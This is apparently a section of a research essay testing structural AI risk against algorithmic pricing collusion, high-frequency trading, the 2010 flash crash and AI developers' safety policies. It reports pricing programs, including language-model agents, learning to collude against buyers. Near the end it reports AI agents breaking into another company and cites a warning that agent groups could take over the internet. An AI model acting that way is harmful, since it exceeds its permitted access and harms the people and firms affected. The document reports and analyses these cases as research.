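The learning rate α is 0.15 in the main setting. A rival's retaliation affects the estimate for a price cut through the last term. In the two-seller example with δ = 0.9, charging 6 forever is worth 360. If the rival ignored a one-period cut to 4, the cut would be worth 40 + 0.9 × 360 = 364, so a program would learn to make it. If both sellers instead charge 4 for two periods after a cut and then return to 6, the cut is worth 357. As the program revisits these cells, its estimate for cutting falls below its estimate for holding the price, and it stops cutting except when it explores.

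Retaliating also has to be worthwhile for the rival. If one program responds to a cut by charging 4, the other earns 32 by also charging 4 but only 24 by charging 6, so low prices after a cut can be best replies to each other.

This explains why the pattern is stable once the programs have found it, but not why they find it. Calvano and colleagues say that the interaction is too complex for analytical results at present, so they ran 1,000 simulations for each setting. They measured the outcome by the profit gain,

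Δ = (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is the average profit per firm, πᴺ is the profit in the one-shot equilibrium and πᴹ is the profit under full collusion. The gain is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. It was between 70 and 90 per cent across the settings they tried, and 85 per cent in the main one. In the two-seller example, 85 per cent would mean a profit of 35.4 each.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because programs that learn badly may also overcharge. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period and observed how the other responded. The other program cut its price from 1.78 to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. After small cuts, both programs went below the imposed price, which is hard to explain as a simple drift back to the starting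 price. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

The researchers also removed the reason to punish by lowering δ to 0.35. The profit gain fell to 16 per cent, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding prices to the nearest available step. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish, also made only modest gains.

None of the programs learned a grim trigger. A random experiment by either one would soon have triggered it and left both stuck at low prices. Instead, they learned to punish a price cut briefly and then return to higher prices, and the threat of that short punishment was still enough to deter cuts. In about half of the main simulations, each program played an exact best reply to the other. On average, the programs lost only 0.2 per cent of their payoff by not playing a best reply.

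### Slow learning and unfamiliar rivals

At mid-range settings, the programs' learning took 850,000 periods on average to converge, which would be about eight years for a shop that repriced every five minutes.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that a firm could train its program in a simulated market, which takes seconds of computing time. This training is useful only if it carries over to an unfamiliar rival. When they paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, so coordination was almost entirely specific to each pair. The gain then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. All the partners were Q-learning programs, so the test doesn't show what would happen against a human or a different kind of software.

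Language models may avoid the delay. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that developers have already trained these models on broad data, so a firm can have one set prices by giving it written instructions, without costly training for that market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024; new version 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer studied experimentally whether such agents collude on their own, which they claim to be the first to do.

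*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) cites earlier work in which language-model agents colluded without explicit instruction or direct communication. In its own experiment, agents acting as firms chose how much of each of several products to produce, and they divided the market between them. For example, if two products cost nothing to make and each sells at 12 minus the total quantity produced of it, two firms that compete in both products each earn 32 at a price of 4. If each firm takes one product instead, each earns 36 at a price of 6. However, a firm that can make one product more cheaply would tend to specialize in it even without collusion, so specialization proves collusion only if it goes further than cost differences would lead to.

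The choice of algorithm also matters. Clark and Ershov report that theorists have not agreed on whether coordination will emerge, and that the effect on competition may depend on how an algorithm learns. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues defend their original result in a reply to Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who had studied programs of a different design. They attribute the difference in results to whether programs explore randomly or mechanically, and maintain that programs that explore randomly learn genuine collusion. Applying their result to a real market still requires knowing which kind of program the sellers use, and firms rarely disclose that.

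Collusion also weakened as markets became more complicated. The profit gain fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four, and to below 60 per cent when one firm entered and left at random. These gains are still large, but they come from a highly simplified market, and Calvano and colleagues tested the complications one at a time.

### Higher prices without punishment

Speed can raise prices even if nobody retaliates. Suppose seller B reprices much faster than seller A and always charges its best reply, (12 + p)/4, where p is A's price. A knows that if it cuts its price, B will follow and win back some of the customers, which makes cutting less attractive. A therefore does best by charging 4.29, and B then charges 4.07. Both prices are above 4 and both sellers earn more than 32, but B gains more than A.

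*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) describes this mechanism. B sets its price because it is the most profitable one at that moment, not to punish A. Neither seller has to be patient or remember past cheating, but A must be confident that B will keep responding. Software makes B's continued response credible because a firm usually updates its pricing program less often than the program updates prices.

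Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from five large American online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two could change prices within the hour, one changed them daily and two weekly. When one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fastest changed their prices for the same product 13 and 34 per cent more often over the next three days than they otherwise would have. The daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest one for identical products, and the weekly retailers about 30 per cent more.

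These differences fit the model, but the retailers also differ in other ways that could affect prices, such as marketing and physical shops. In a simulation from the October 2021 version of the paper, Brown and MacKay estimate that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent, and reduced consumer surplus (buyers' gain from their purchases) by 4 per cent. They compare this with a market in which all retailers reprice at the same time. Nobody observed that market, so the estimates depend on the model of demand.

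Sellers can also raise prices unintentionally through their pricing rules. On Amazon, one bookseller's program priced a book at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival's program charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the book eventually cost nearly 24 million dollars. Brown and MacKay point out that this was not an equilibrium, because either seller would have gained by changing its rule.

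### German petrol stations

The strongest field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report price changes immediately to a public authority. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

The stations don't disclose whether they use the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, list four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these measures came within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

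Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that affect profits. A better manager, for example, might buy the software and also negotiate better deals. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that headquarters had helped pay for the software. They estimated with this method that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent.

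| Local market | Effect on margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | no significant change |
| Two or three stations, some adopt | no increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | almost 40 per cent higher |

If the software had only improved demand forecasts, stations without competitors should have gained too. The table suggests that the software changed how stations compete. Collusion would also explain why the gains required every station to adopt. High prices last only if every station expects to lose by cutting them. A station with software can match a rival's cut at once, which removes the rival's reason to cut. But if the rival still sets prices by hand, the station with software can undercut it and keep the extra customers until someone notices.

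The result also counts against unequal pricing speed, the mechanism in Brown and MacKay's model, as the main cause in this market, since one fast station should then have been enough to raise prices. Brown and MacKay suggest that the cause may be collusion or rules that tie each station's price to the other's. In the January 2021 version of their paper, Assad and colleagues found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing. This delay favours learning over fixed rules, which would probably have raised margins sooner. After adoption, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase.

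The researchers couldn't see which software each station used, so they couldn't tell whether rivals had bought the same product. Using brand adoption to predict station adoption removes the influence of individual managers, but if a brand changed its pricing policy when it introduced the software, the estimate would include the effect of that change. The estimated average effect rose from 9 per cent in the 2021 version, which used three signs of adoption, to 15 per cent in the later one. The estimate for markets where every station adopted hardly changed, going from 38 per cent in two-station markets to almost 40 per cent in markets with two or three stations.

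### The sellers gain and the buyers lose

The two-seller example shows who gains and who loses under each mechanism. Losses to buyers are relative to the competitive price of 4.

| | Prices | Sellers' profits | Sellers' total gain | Buyers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speed, no collusion | 4 and 4 | 32 and 32 | 0 | 0 |
| One seller reprices faster | 4.29 and 4.07 | 32.1 and 33.2 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
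| Full collusion | 6 and 6 | 36 and 36 | 8 | 28 |

If the players are the sellers, claim (b) fails, because software makes both of them better off. The equilibrium that is bad for the sellers is the old, competitive one, and software helps them to escape it. Counting the buyers as players doesn't change this, because the sellers still prefer the high price, which is therefore not Pareto-inferior to the competitive one. (The compensation test does condemn it, since the sellers gain far less than the buyers lose.)

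Whether algorithmic pricing is an example of structural AI risk therefore depends on the definition. It fits the broad definition well, because the sellers need not intend harm and the software works as it should, yet buyers pay more because AI changed the sellers' incentives. It isn't evidence for the narrower claim that AI traps rational actors in an outcome worse for all of them, since the harm falls on buyers rather than sellers.

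The petrol results also suggest that adopting the software is a game. Suppose the software costs each seller 1 and raises each one's profit by 3.4, but only if both adopt it. A seller that adopts alone loses 1, while two that adopt together gain 2.4 each. This is a stag hunt in which customers are better off if the sellers fail to cooperate. Measures that build trust between petrol stations would therefore raise prices, although the same measures between AI developers could protect the public.

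For AI races, the pricing evidence matters mainly because it suggests that rivals can restrain one another without an agreement if they see each other's moves and respond quickly, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. Petrol stations are an unusually easy case, however, because every price is public and a station can reverse a cut within minutes. An AI developer can hide a new model for months, and its rivals can't undo the progress it has made.

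### Shared software and the RealPage cases

Competition authorities usually look for communication between competitors. Clark and Ershov explain that if firms independently adopt pricing software that learns to keep prices high, they would not be breaking competition law in most jurisdictions. Two Q-learning programs could therefore cost buyers as much as a cartel without any agreement for authorities to prosecute.

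The situation changes when competitors give their data to one company that advises them all on prices. Economists call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with that company as the hub. American renters and governments have accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, of running one. According to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used the software to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

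RealPage denies that its software harms renters. The MortgagePoint's *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm* (2025) quotes RealPage's lawyer as saying that the private data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies because it included rents that were typically lower than advertised ones. Landlords were also free to ignore the software's recommendations.

The main cases have ended in settlements so far, without a finding of wrongdoing:

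- **Federal government.** RealPage agreed in November 2025 to settle with the US Department of Justice, without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing. The proposed terms barred it from using current private data to recommend rents, and required any private data used to train the software to be at least a year old. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported.
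- **Renters.** In October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to about 360 million dollars in settlements between renters and dozens of landlords, according to Monterose (2026), in *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*. The renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), state that the landlords deny all the allegations and that the court has not decided who is right. RealPage is not part of these settlements and the case against it continues, as reported in Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*.
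- **States and cities.** Greystar, the largest American landlord, paid nine states 7 million dollars to settle a separate suit. North Carolina's own case was still active in May 2026. The governors of California and New York signed laws against rent-setting software in October 2025, and cities including Philadelphia and Seattle have passed ordinances against it.

If the allegations are true, this was ordinary coordination through software. RealPage collected the data and landlords chose to supply it, so a court could hold particular people and firms responsible. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test also has a different result here than it would for independent programs, because stopping RealPage alone from pooling current data could remove much of the alleged harm.

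Harrington (2024) proposes a statistical test for whether firms coordinated their decisions to adopt a third party's pricing software, which can be hard to tell from prices alone. The average price that adopters charge should rise with the number of adopters if the firms coordinated, but not if they decided independently. The German results are a reason for caution, because margins rose only where every station adopted the software, and programs that learned separately to punish price cuts could produce the same pattern.

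Restrictions on private data wouldn't affect those stations, whose software can learn from public prices. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could instead obtain a suspect program and test it in a simulated market, which they could never do with a human manager. Clark and Ershov would flag a program that answers a rival's price cut with a trigger strategy to keep prices high. Such a test could catch programs that learned to punish price cuts, but not the mechanism that Brown and MacKay describe. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (MacKay 2022) treats this mechanism as a separate harm to consumers that arises without collusion. A fast program that undercuts its rival looks competitive when an inspector tests it alone, even though the rival charges more because it expects to be undercut.

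## Testing against automated trading and flash crashes

Financial markets automated early, and they offer two cases that are easy to confuse. The first is the years-long race between trading firms to be faster than each other, which looks like an equilibrium. The second, which may not have been an equilibrium, is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered in well under an hour. Both mostly involved simple automation rather than modern AI.

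### Why microseconds are worth paying for

Most exchanges trade continuously and process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share at 100.01, and news then makes the share worth 100.05. Every firm sees the news at the same moment. The seller sends a message to cancel its offer, while its rivals send orders to buy at the old price. If the seller and nine rivals are equally fast, a rival's order arrives first nine times out of ten, and that rival gains 0.04 per share at the seller's expense. Economists call this latency arbitrage, or "sniping".

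Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the arms race on the design of the market. Because the exchange processes orders one by one, the first trader to react to news profits even when everyone receives it at once. Firms that post offers expect faster traders to sometimes "snipe" them, trading at their outdated prices before they can update them, so they leave a wider gap between their buying and selling prices. Investors then pay for the snipers' profits through this wider gap whenever they trade.

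One of the paper's examples is a cable between New York and Chicago, completed in 2010 for about 300 million dollars, that cut a message's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds. The paper also studies two products that track the same index of American shares. When the price of one moves first, traders can briefly profit from the gap. Competition shortened the typical opportunity from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, so firms needed to be faster, but the profit from each opportunity hardly changed.

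Suppose two firms compete for sniping profits worth 10 a year, and faster equipment costs 3. Equally fast firms share the profits, but a faster firm takes them all.

| | B stays slow | B buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays slow** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **A buys speed** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each firm does better by buying speed whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither bought it, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. This holds as long as the equipment costs less than half the prize. New firms can add to the waste, because a third firm could buy the equipment and still make a small profit. The three would then spend a total of 9 to compete for 10.

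Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at a single price. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which is one case in 10,000. The rest of the time, several firms would see that the share was worth 100.05 and bid against each other, pushing the price towards that value, and the seller would also have time to cancel the order.

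### Measuring the race

Ordinary market data show completed trades and the orders still waiting, so they show the winner of a race but not the losers. This makes it hard to know whether a race took place, as NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* explains. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved the problem by using nine weeks of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015, which include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. If several firms tried to act on the same price within a tiny fraction of a second, that is evidence of a race.

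They found about one race per minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds and accounted for about 20 per cent of trading volume. Six firms accounted for over 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

The average race was worth only about half the smallest step by which a price can move. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races together act like a tax of 0.5 basis points on trading, or £5 on every £100,000 traded. They also estimate that a market design without latency arbitrage would reduce the market's cost of liquidity (roughly, what investors pay to trade immediately) by 17 per cent. Assuming that other exchanges resemble London's, extending the results to stock markets worldwide gives total stakes of around $5 billion a year.

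American futures trading shows a similar pattern. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) studied the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. On normal days, the fastest traders accounted for 34 per cent of purchases that took up an existing offer. Their share was 58 per cent for the last 100 contracts before the price rose, and 15 per cent for the first 100 afterwards. This is consistent with sniping, but without data on failed orders, the researchers couldn't rule out that these traders were acting on private information.

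### How well the speed race fits the definition

The race may be the closest observed match to a prisoner's dilemma created by automation. Claim (a), that the players could all do better, holds in the example because each firm gets 2 but could have had 5. Investors lose 10 whether the firms are slow or fast, so they wouldn't object if the firms agreed to stay slow. The main losers from such an agreement would be the companies that build cables and microwave links. The race also passes Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because a firm that dropped out would leave its share of the profits to the others.

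However, the London data don't prove that the firms are in this game, because they measure the prize but not what firms spend on speed or how much profit they keep. If only a few firms can compete and they keep most of the prize, the waste is small and the main effect is a transfer from investors to fast traders.

Claim (b), that automation left everyone worse off than before, has less support. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies' shares, so investors may be better off overall despite paying for the race. The incentive to snipe also predates microsecond trading, though automation greatly increased the investment needed to win. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a 1998 study of the "SOES bandits", who profited from dealers' outdated prices on the NASDAQ exchange.

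Investors and firms would also benefit most from different remedies. An agreement to stay slow would give each firm 5 and leave investors paying 10. Batch auctions would save investors the 10 but reduce each firm's profit from sniping from 2 to 0. Firms that still profit from the race therefore have a reason to oppose batch auctions, and so do exchanges that earn money by renting firms space beside the exchanges' computers.

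### The crash of 6 May 2010

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. Traders were nervous about Greek debt that day. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
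| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars |
| 2:41–2:44 | Fast traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them; the price falls 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Waiting buy orders are below 1% of their morning level, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
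| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price stabilizes and then recovers |
| about 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It therefore sold more when volume rose, as if high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. But fast traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which the report calls a "hot potato" effect, and this raised volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts.

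A simple calculation shows how such a rule can feed on itself. Let V be the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the fund, and suppose each contract the fund sells leads to k trades in total, as traders pass it on. The fund's sales in the next minute are then

Sₜ₊₁ = 0.09(V + kSₜ)

If V is 20,000 and each contract changes hands once (k = 1), sales settle at about 2,000 contracts per minute. If each contract changes hands eight times (k = 8), sales settle at about 6,400 per minute. If k is more than 11, sales keep growing until something breaks the loop.

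The loop doesn't explain the whole crash, though. The fund sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards. It sold more than twice as fast while prices were rising as it had while they were falling, but by then buyers had returned.

The second stage took place in individual shares. Many firms' programs stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. Some feared bad data, others a disaster they hadn't heard about yet. Many firms withdrew completely. Sell orders then reached "stub quotes", which dealers post far from the market price only to satisfy an obligation to quote, and some shares traded for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level, so sales at half price stood.

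### Did fast traders behave differently in the crash?

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before it, from more than 15,000 accounts. Among accounts that traded heavily but held few contracts at any time, they classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They then estimated how each group's holdings moved with prices, second by second.

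The relationship did not change significantly for the high-frequency traders as prices fell. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts on 6 May or the earlier days, and they sold when they approached their usual limits. The relationship did change for the market makers, some of whom did not trade at all that day. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000.

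Programs can therefore contribute to a crash while doing exactly what they do on a quiet day. This supports the structural view that harm doesn't require a malfunction, but it doesn't clear the fast traders of responsibility, because trading behavior that is harmless when there are plenty of buyers can push prices down when buyers are scarce.

### Equilibrium or brief failure

The crash was probably not a Nash equilibrium, because the mutual fund would almost certainly have gained by selling differently. In an earlier sale of similar size, the fund combined manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time it used the cruder rule in a falling market, which drove down the price of the contracts it was selling.

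The speed of the recovery also suggests a temporary failure. Prices stopped falling after a five-second pause that changed nobody's long-term interests. This alone doesn't rule out an equilibrium, because withdrawing may have been each trader's best reply to the others' withdrawal, as in a bank run. The pause could then have worked by changing what traders expected of each other. But the firms reported checking their data and risk limits, which suggests that many were trying to find out what was happening rather than responding to a rival's known strategy.

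Vulnerability to crashes is a better candidate for an equilibrium than a crash is. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a model by Huang and Wang (2008) in which staying ready to trade is costly, so market makers keep too little capacity to absorb a sudden wave of selling. Suppose ten traders can each hold 600 contracts, for a total of 6,000, and sell orders temporarily exceed buy orders by 30,000 contracts. If one trader increases its capacity fivefold, the total rises only to 8,400. That trader pays for the extra capacity every day and the crash still happens, so it has no reason to add capacity alone.

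Even so, the traders might not all be better off with more capacity, because crashes are rare and ordinary investors bear some of the losses. Showing claim (a) would require comparing the cost of the extra capacity with what the traders themselves lose in crashes. The vulnerability did persist after the crash, since a similar event hit the US government bond market in October 2014.

Budish and colleagues argued in a letter to the CFTC that batch auctions would make small flash crashes less likely, because more buyers and sellers would be willing to post orders. This links the crash to the race for speed, but batch auctions might not fix both, because a fund could still follow a rule of selling 9 per cent of each minute's volume in a market with ten auctions per second.

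### What the Sarao case changes

In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London-based trader, with manipulating the E-mini market over several years, including on the day of the crash. His program placed large sell orders a few steps above the market price and kept moving them so that they wouldn't trade. This practice, called spoofing, is meant to make other traders think that many people want to sell.

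According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao admitted using the program for more than four hours on 6 May. Its orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell side of the order book. He also admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders, and pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that he cooperated with prosecutors and received a year of home detention in 2020.

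How much Sarao contributed to the crash is disputed. In *The Flash Crash* (2016), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin attributed it to market conditions and the badly executed sale. They thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. The British judge who ruled on his extradition also expressed doubt, and noted that prosecutors had accused Sarao of spoofing on some 400 trading days, according to Fortune's *Soon to be extradited flash crash trader faces 350 years in jail* (2016). Sarao cancelled the program's orders at 2:40, a minute before the steepest part of the fall began, but they may already have discouraged buyers.

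The 400 days suggest that spoofing wasn't enough to cause a crash, but the same argument applies to the fund's sale, because traders had made two single-day sales at least as large in the previous year without a crash like this one. The most likely explanation is a combination of causes. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit", though he wrote this years before Sarao was charged.

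The crash is therefore a questionable example of harm without malice, and it doesn't clearly count as structural risk if that category excludes malice. The example still works if structure is a perspective, because one can ask how much the fund's selling rule and the traders' low capacity added to the danger, with or without Sarao. That question has no precise answer yet, since nobody can rerun the afternoon without his orders.

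### Traders that learn

The fund's program followed a fixed rule and did not learn. Much of the speed race concerned cables, antennas and the location of computers. These cases show that automation can change incentives and create feedback loops, but not what happens when trading programs develop their own strategies.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulate trading programs that have private information about an asset and use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to decide how much to trade. The programs learn to trade less aggressively than they would under competition, and earn more as a result.

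Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth 12 more than its current price, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. If they compete, each buys 4 units and earns 16, and the price rises by 8. If each buys only 3, each earns 18 and the price rises by 6. The traders gain, but the price now reflects half of what they know instead of two-thirds, so it is a worse guide for everyone else.

The paper finds two routes to this result. In some conditions, the programs punish aggressive trading, much as pricing programs learn to punish price cuts. In others, they share a learning error. A program that loses money on an aggressive trade because of random price movements may rarely try one again, even if such trades would pay on average. If all the programs become too cautious in this way, the outcome can last without any punishment. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because any one program could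 gain by trading more.

Unlike in the arms race, speed plays no part in this model, because all orders in a period trade at the same price, as in a batch auction. This suggests that batch auctions wouldn't prevent this kind of collusion. However, the model is a simulation, so it isn't evidence that real trading firms' programs collude.

### What regulators expect

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models or data might take similar positions and then sell together under stress. It added that autonomous trading models could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. In October 2025 the international Financial Stability Board listed dependence on a few suppliers and correlated behaviour among the vulnerabilities to monitor, and found that authorities' monitoring was still at an early stage. The House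 of Commons Treasury Committee criticized British authorities in January 2026 for waiting to see what happened, and called for stress tests designed around AI.

These are mostly warnings about what could happen. To illustrate the worry about similar models, suppose ten funds each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly selling after a shock. The chance that at least five do so is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten rely on the same model and always make the same mistake together, the chance is 1 in 20. However, this shared error can occur without any change in the funds' incentives. The worry becomes a claim about equilibrium if each fund sells because it expects the others to, or if each keeps using the popular model because it would lose business by choosing another.

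### Evidence that would separate AI from speed

To show that AI, and not just faster trading, had shifted an equilibrium, researchers would need several kinds of evidence:

1. **Effects at equal speed.** Prices or trading costs change after firms adopt learning programs, even in batch auctions or other markets where being faster gives no advantage.
2. **Effects that depend on rivals' adoption.** The change appears when competing firms adopt such programs, and not when a single firm does, as happened with German petrol stations.
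3. **Responses to a forced change.** A regulator makes one program trade more aggressively in a simulated market, as researchers did with pricing programs. If the others don't retaliate and the aggressive program earns more, the cause is probably a learning error, not punishment.
4. **Correlation beyond shared news.** Firms using the same model buy and sell together more often than firms using different models that received the same information.
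5. **Losses for the players themselves.** Each firm would lose by giving up AI alone, yet all of them would earn more if none used it.

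## Testing against the conduct of AI developers

Although AI developers don't publish their payoffs, we can observe their safety policies, announced pauses and responses to each other's appeals. This conduct can count for or against a race model only where that model's predictions differ from those of other models, so a test has to start by stating each model's predictions.

The table sets out what four of the models described earlier predict about developers' conduct, including the pacing model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

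| Model | What developers should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot prisoner's dilemma | No firm gives up revenue or a lead for safety unless something forces it to | One firm pauses alone, at a real cost and with no private benefit |
| Stag hunt | Firms offer restraint if others match it, and keep to it once they are confident | A firm races on after learning that its rivals have held back |
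| Pacing model | Leaders slow down as they come to see more danger | Leaders see much more danger and go no slower |
| Selection | Careful firms lose ground | Careful firms hold or gain market share for years |

An offer to hold back if the rival does too is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, because players in both games prefer mutual restraint to a race. If the rival does hold back, a player still gains by racing in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt.

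### Safety policies that mention competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

When OpenAI announced this version, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

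How much the promise about overall risk constrains OpenAI depends on how much danger a second careless developer adds. If one unsafe system already creates all the danger, OpenAI could relax its requirements without raising overall risk, but if each unsafe system adds danger, relaxing them would break the promise. OpenAI can therefore follow a careless rival only where a second careless developer adds little risk, as the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt versions of the race assume.

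Anthropic was more open about changing its policy because of competition. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment in February. Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem", arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from recommendations for the whole industry, which it aims to follow where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In July, Version 3.4 still had an appendix on competitors.

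This is almost a textbook statement of a stag hunt, but Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it loosened the pledge because of what it expected rivals to do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could trigger very costly measures or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. A company without competitors would also have had some version of that problem.

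There is less evidence about what developers actually do before a release. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A race model would predict this, but OpenAI says in its framework that more frequent releases require automated tests that keep up. If software can do in a day what took people a week, shorter reviews may be just as thorough. Telling whether the reviews became less thorough would require some measure of what they covered, as well as how long they took.

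### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by more than 1,300 computer scientists, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI. The letter is evidence of how much danger researchers perceive, but because signing requires little sacrifice, it is weak evidence of what companies would give up.

The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google between July and September. OpenAI says it paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic says it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described the frontier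 that month as "sort of paused", although the companies had no formal agreement. He also pointed to a White House plan to vet the most capable models before wide release, which could slow developers down regardless of what they expected of each other.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

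Amodei proposed three steps, but Anthropic committed to taking only one without waiting for others. It would admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with employee-like access who could check whether it kept its promises. Another step, common limits on the pace of progress, would need other companies to join, and Amodei noted that some forms of coordination were legally difficult without government support. The last step depended on governments, including authoritarian ones.

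OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. In the pacing model, withholding capabilities would make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that keeps developing but stops releasing has a larger hidden lead, and its rivals have more reason to suspect one.

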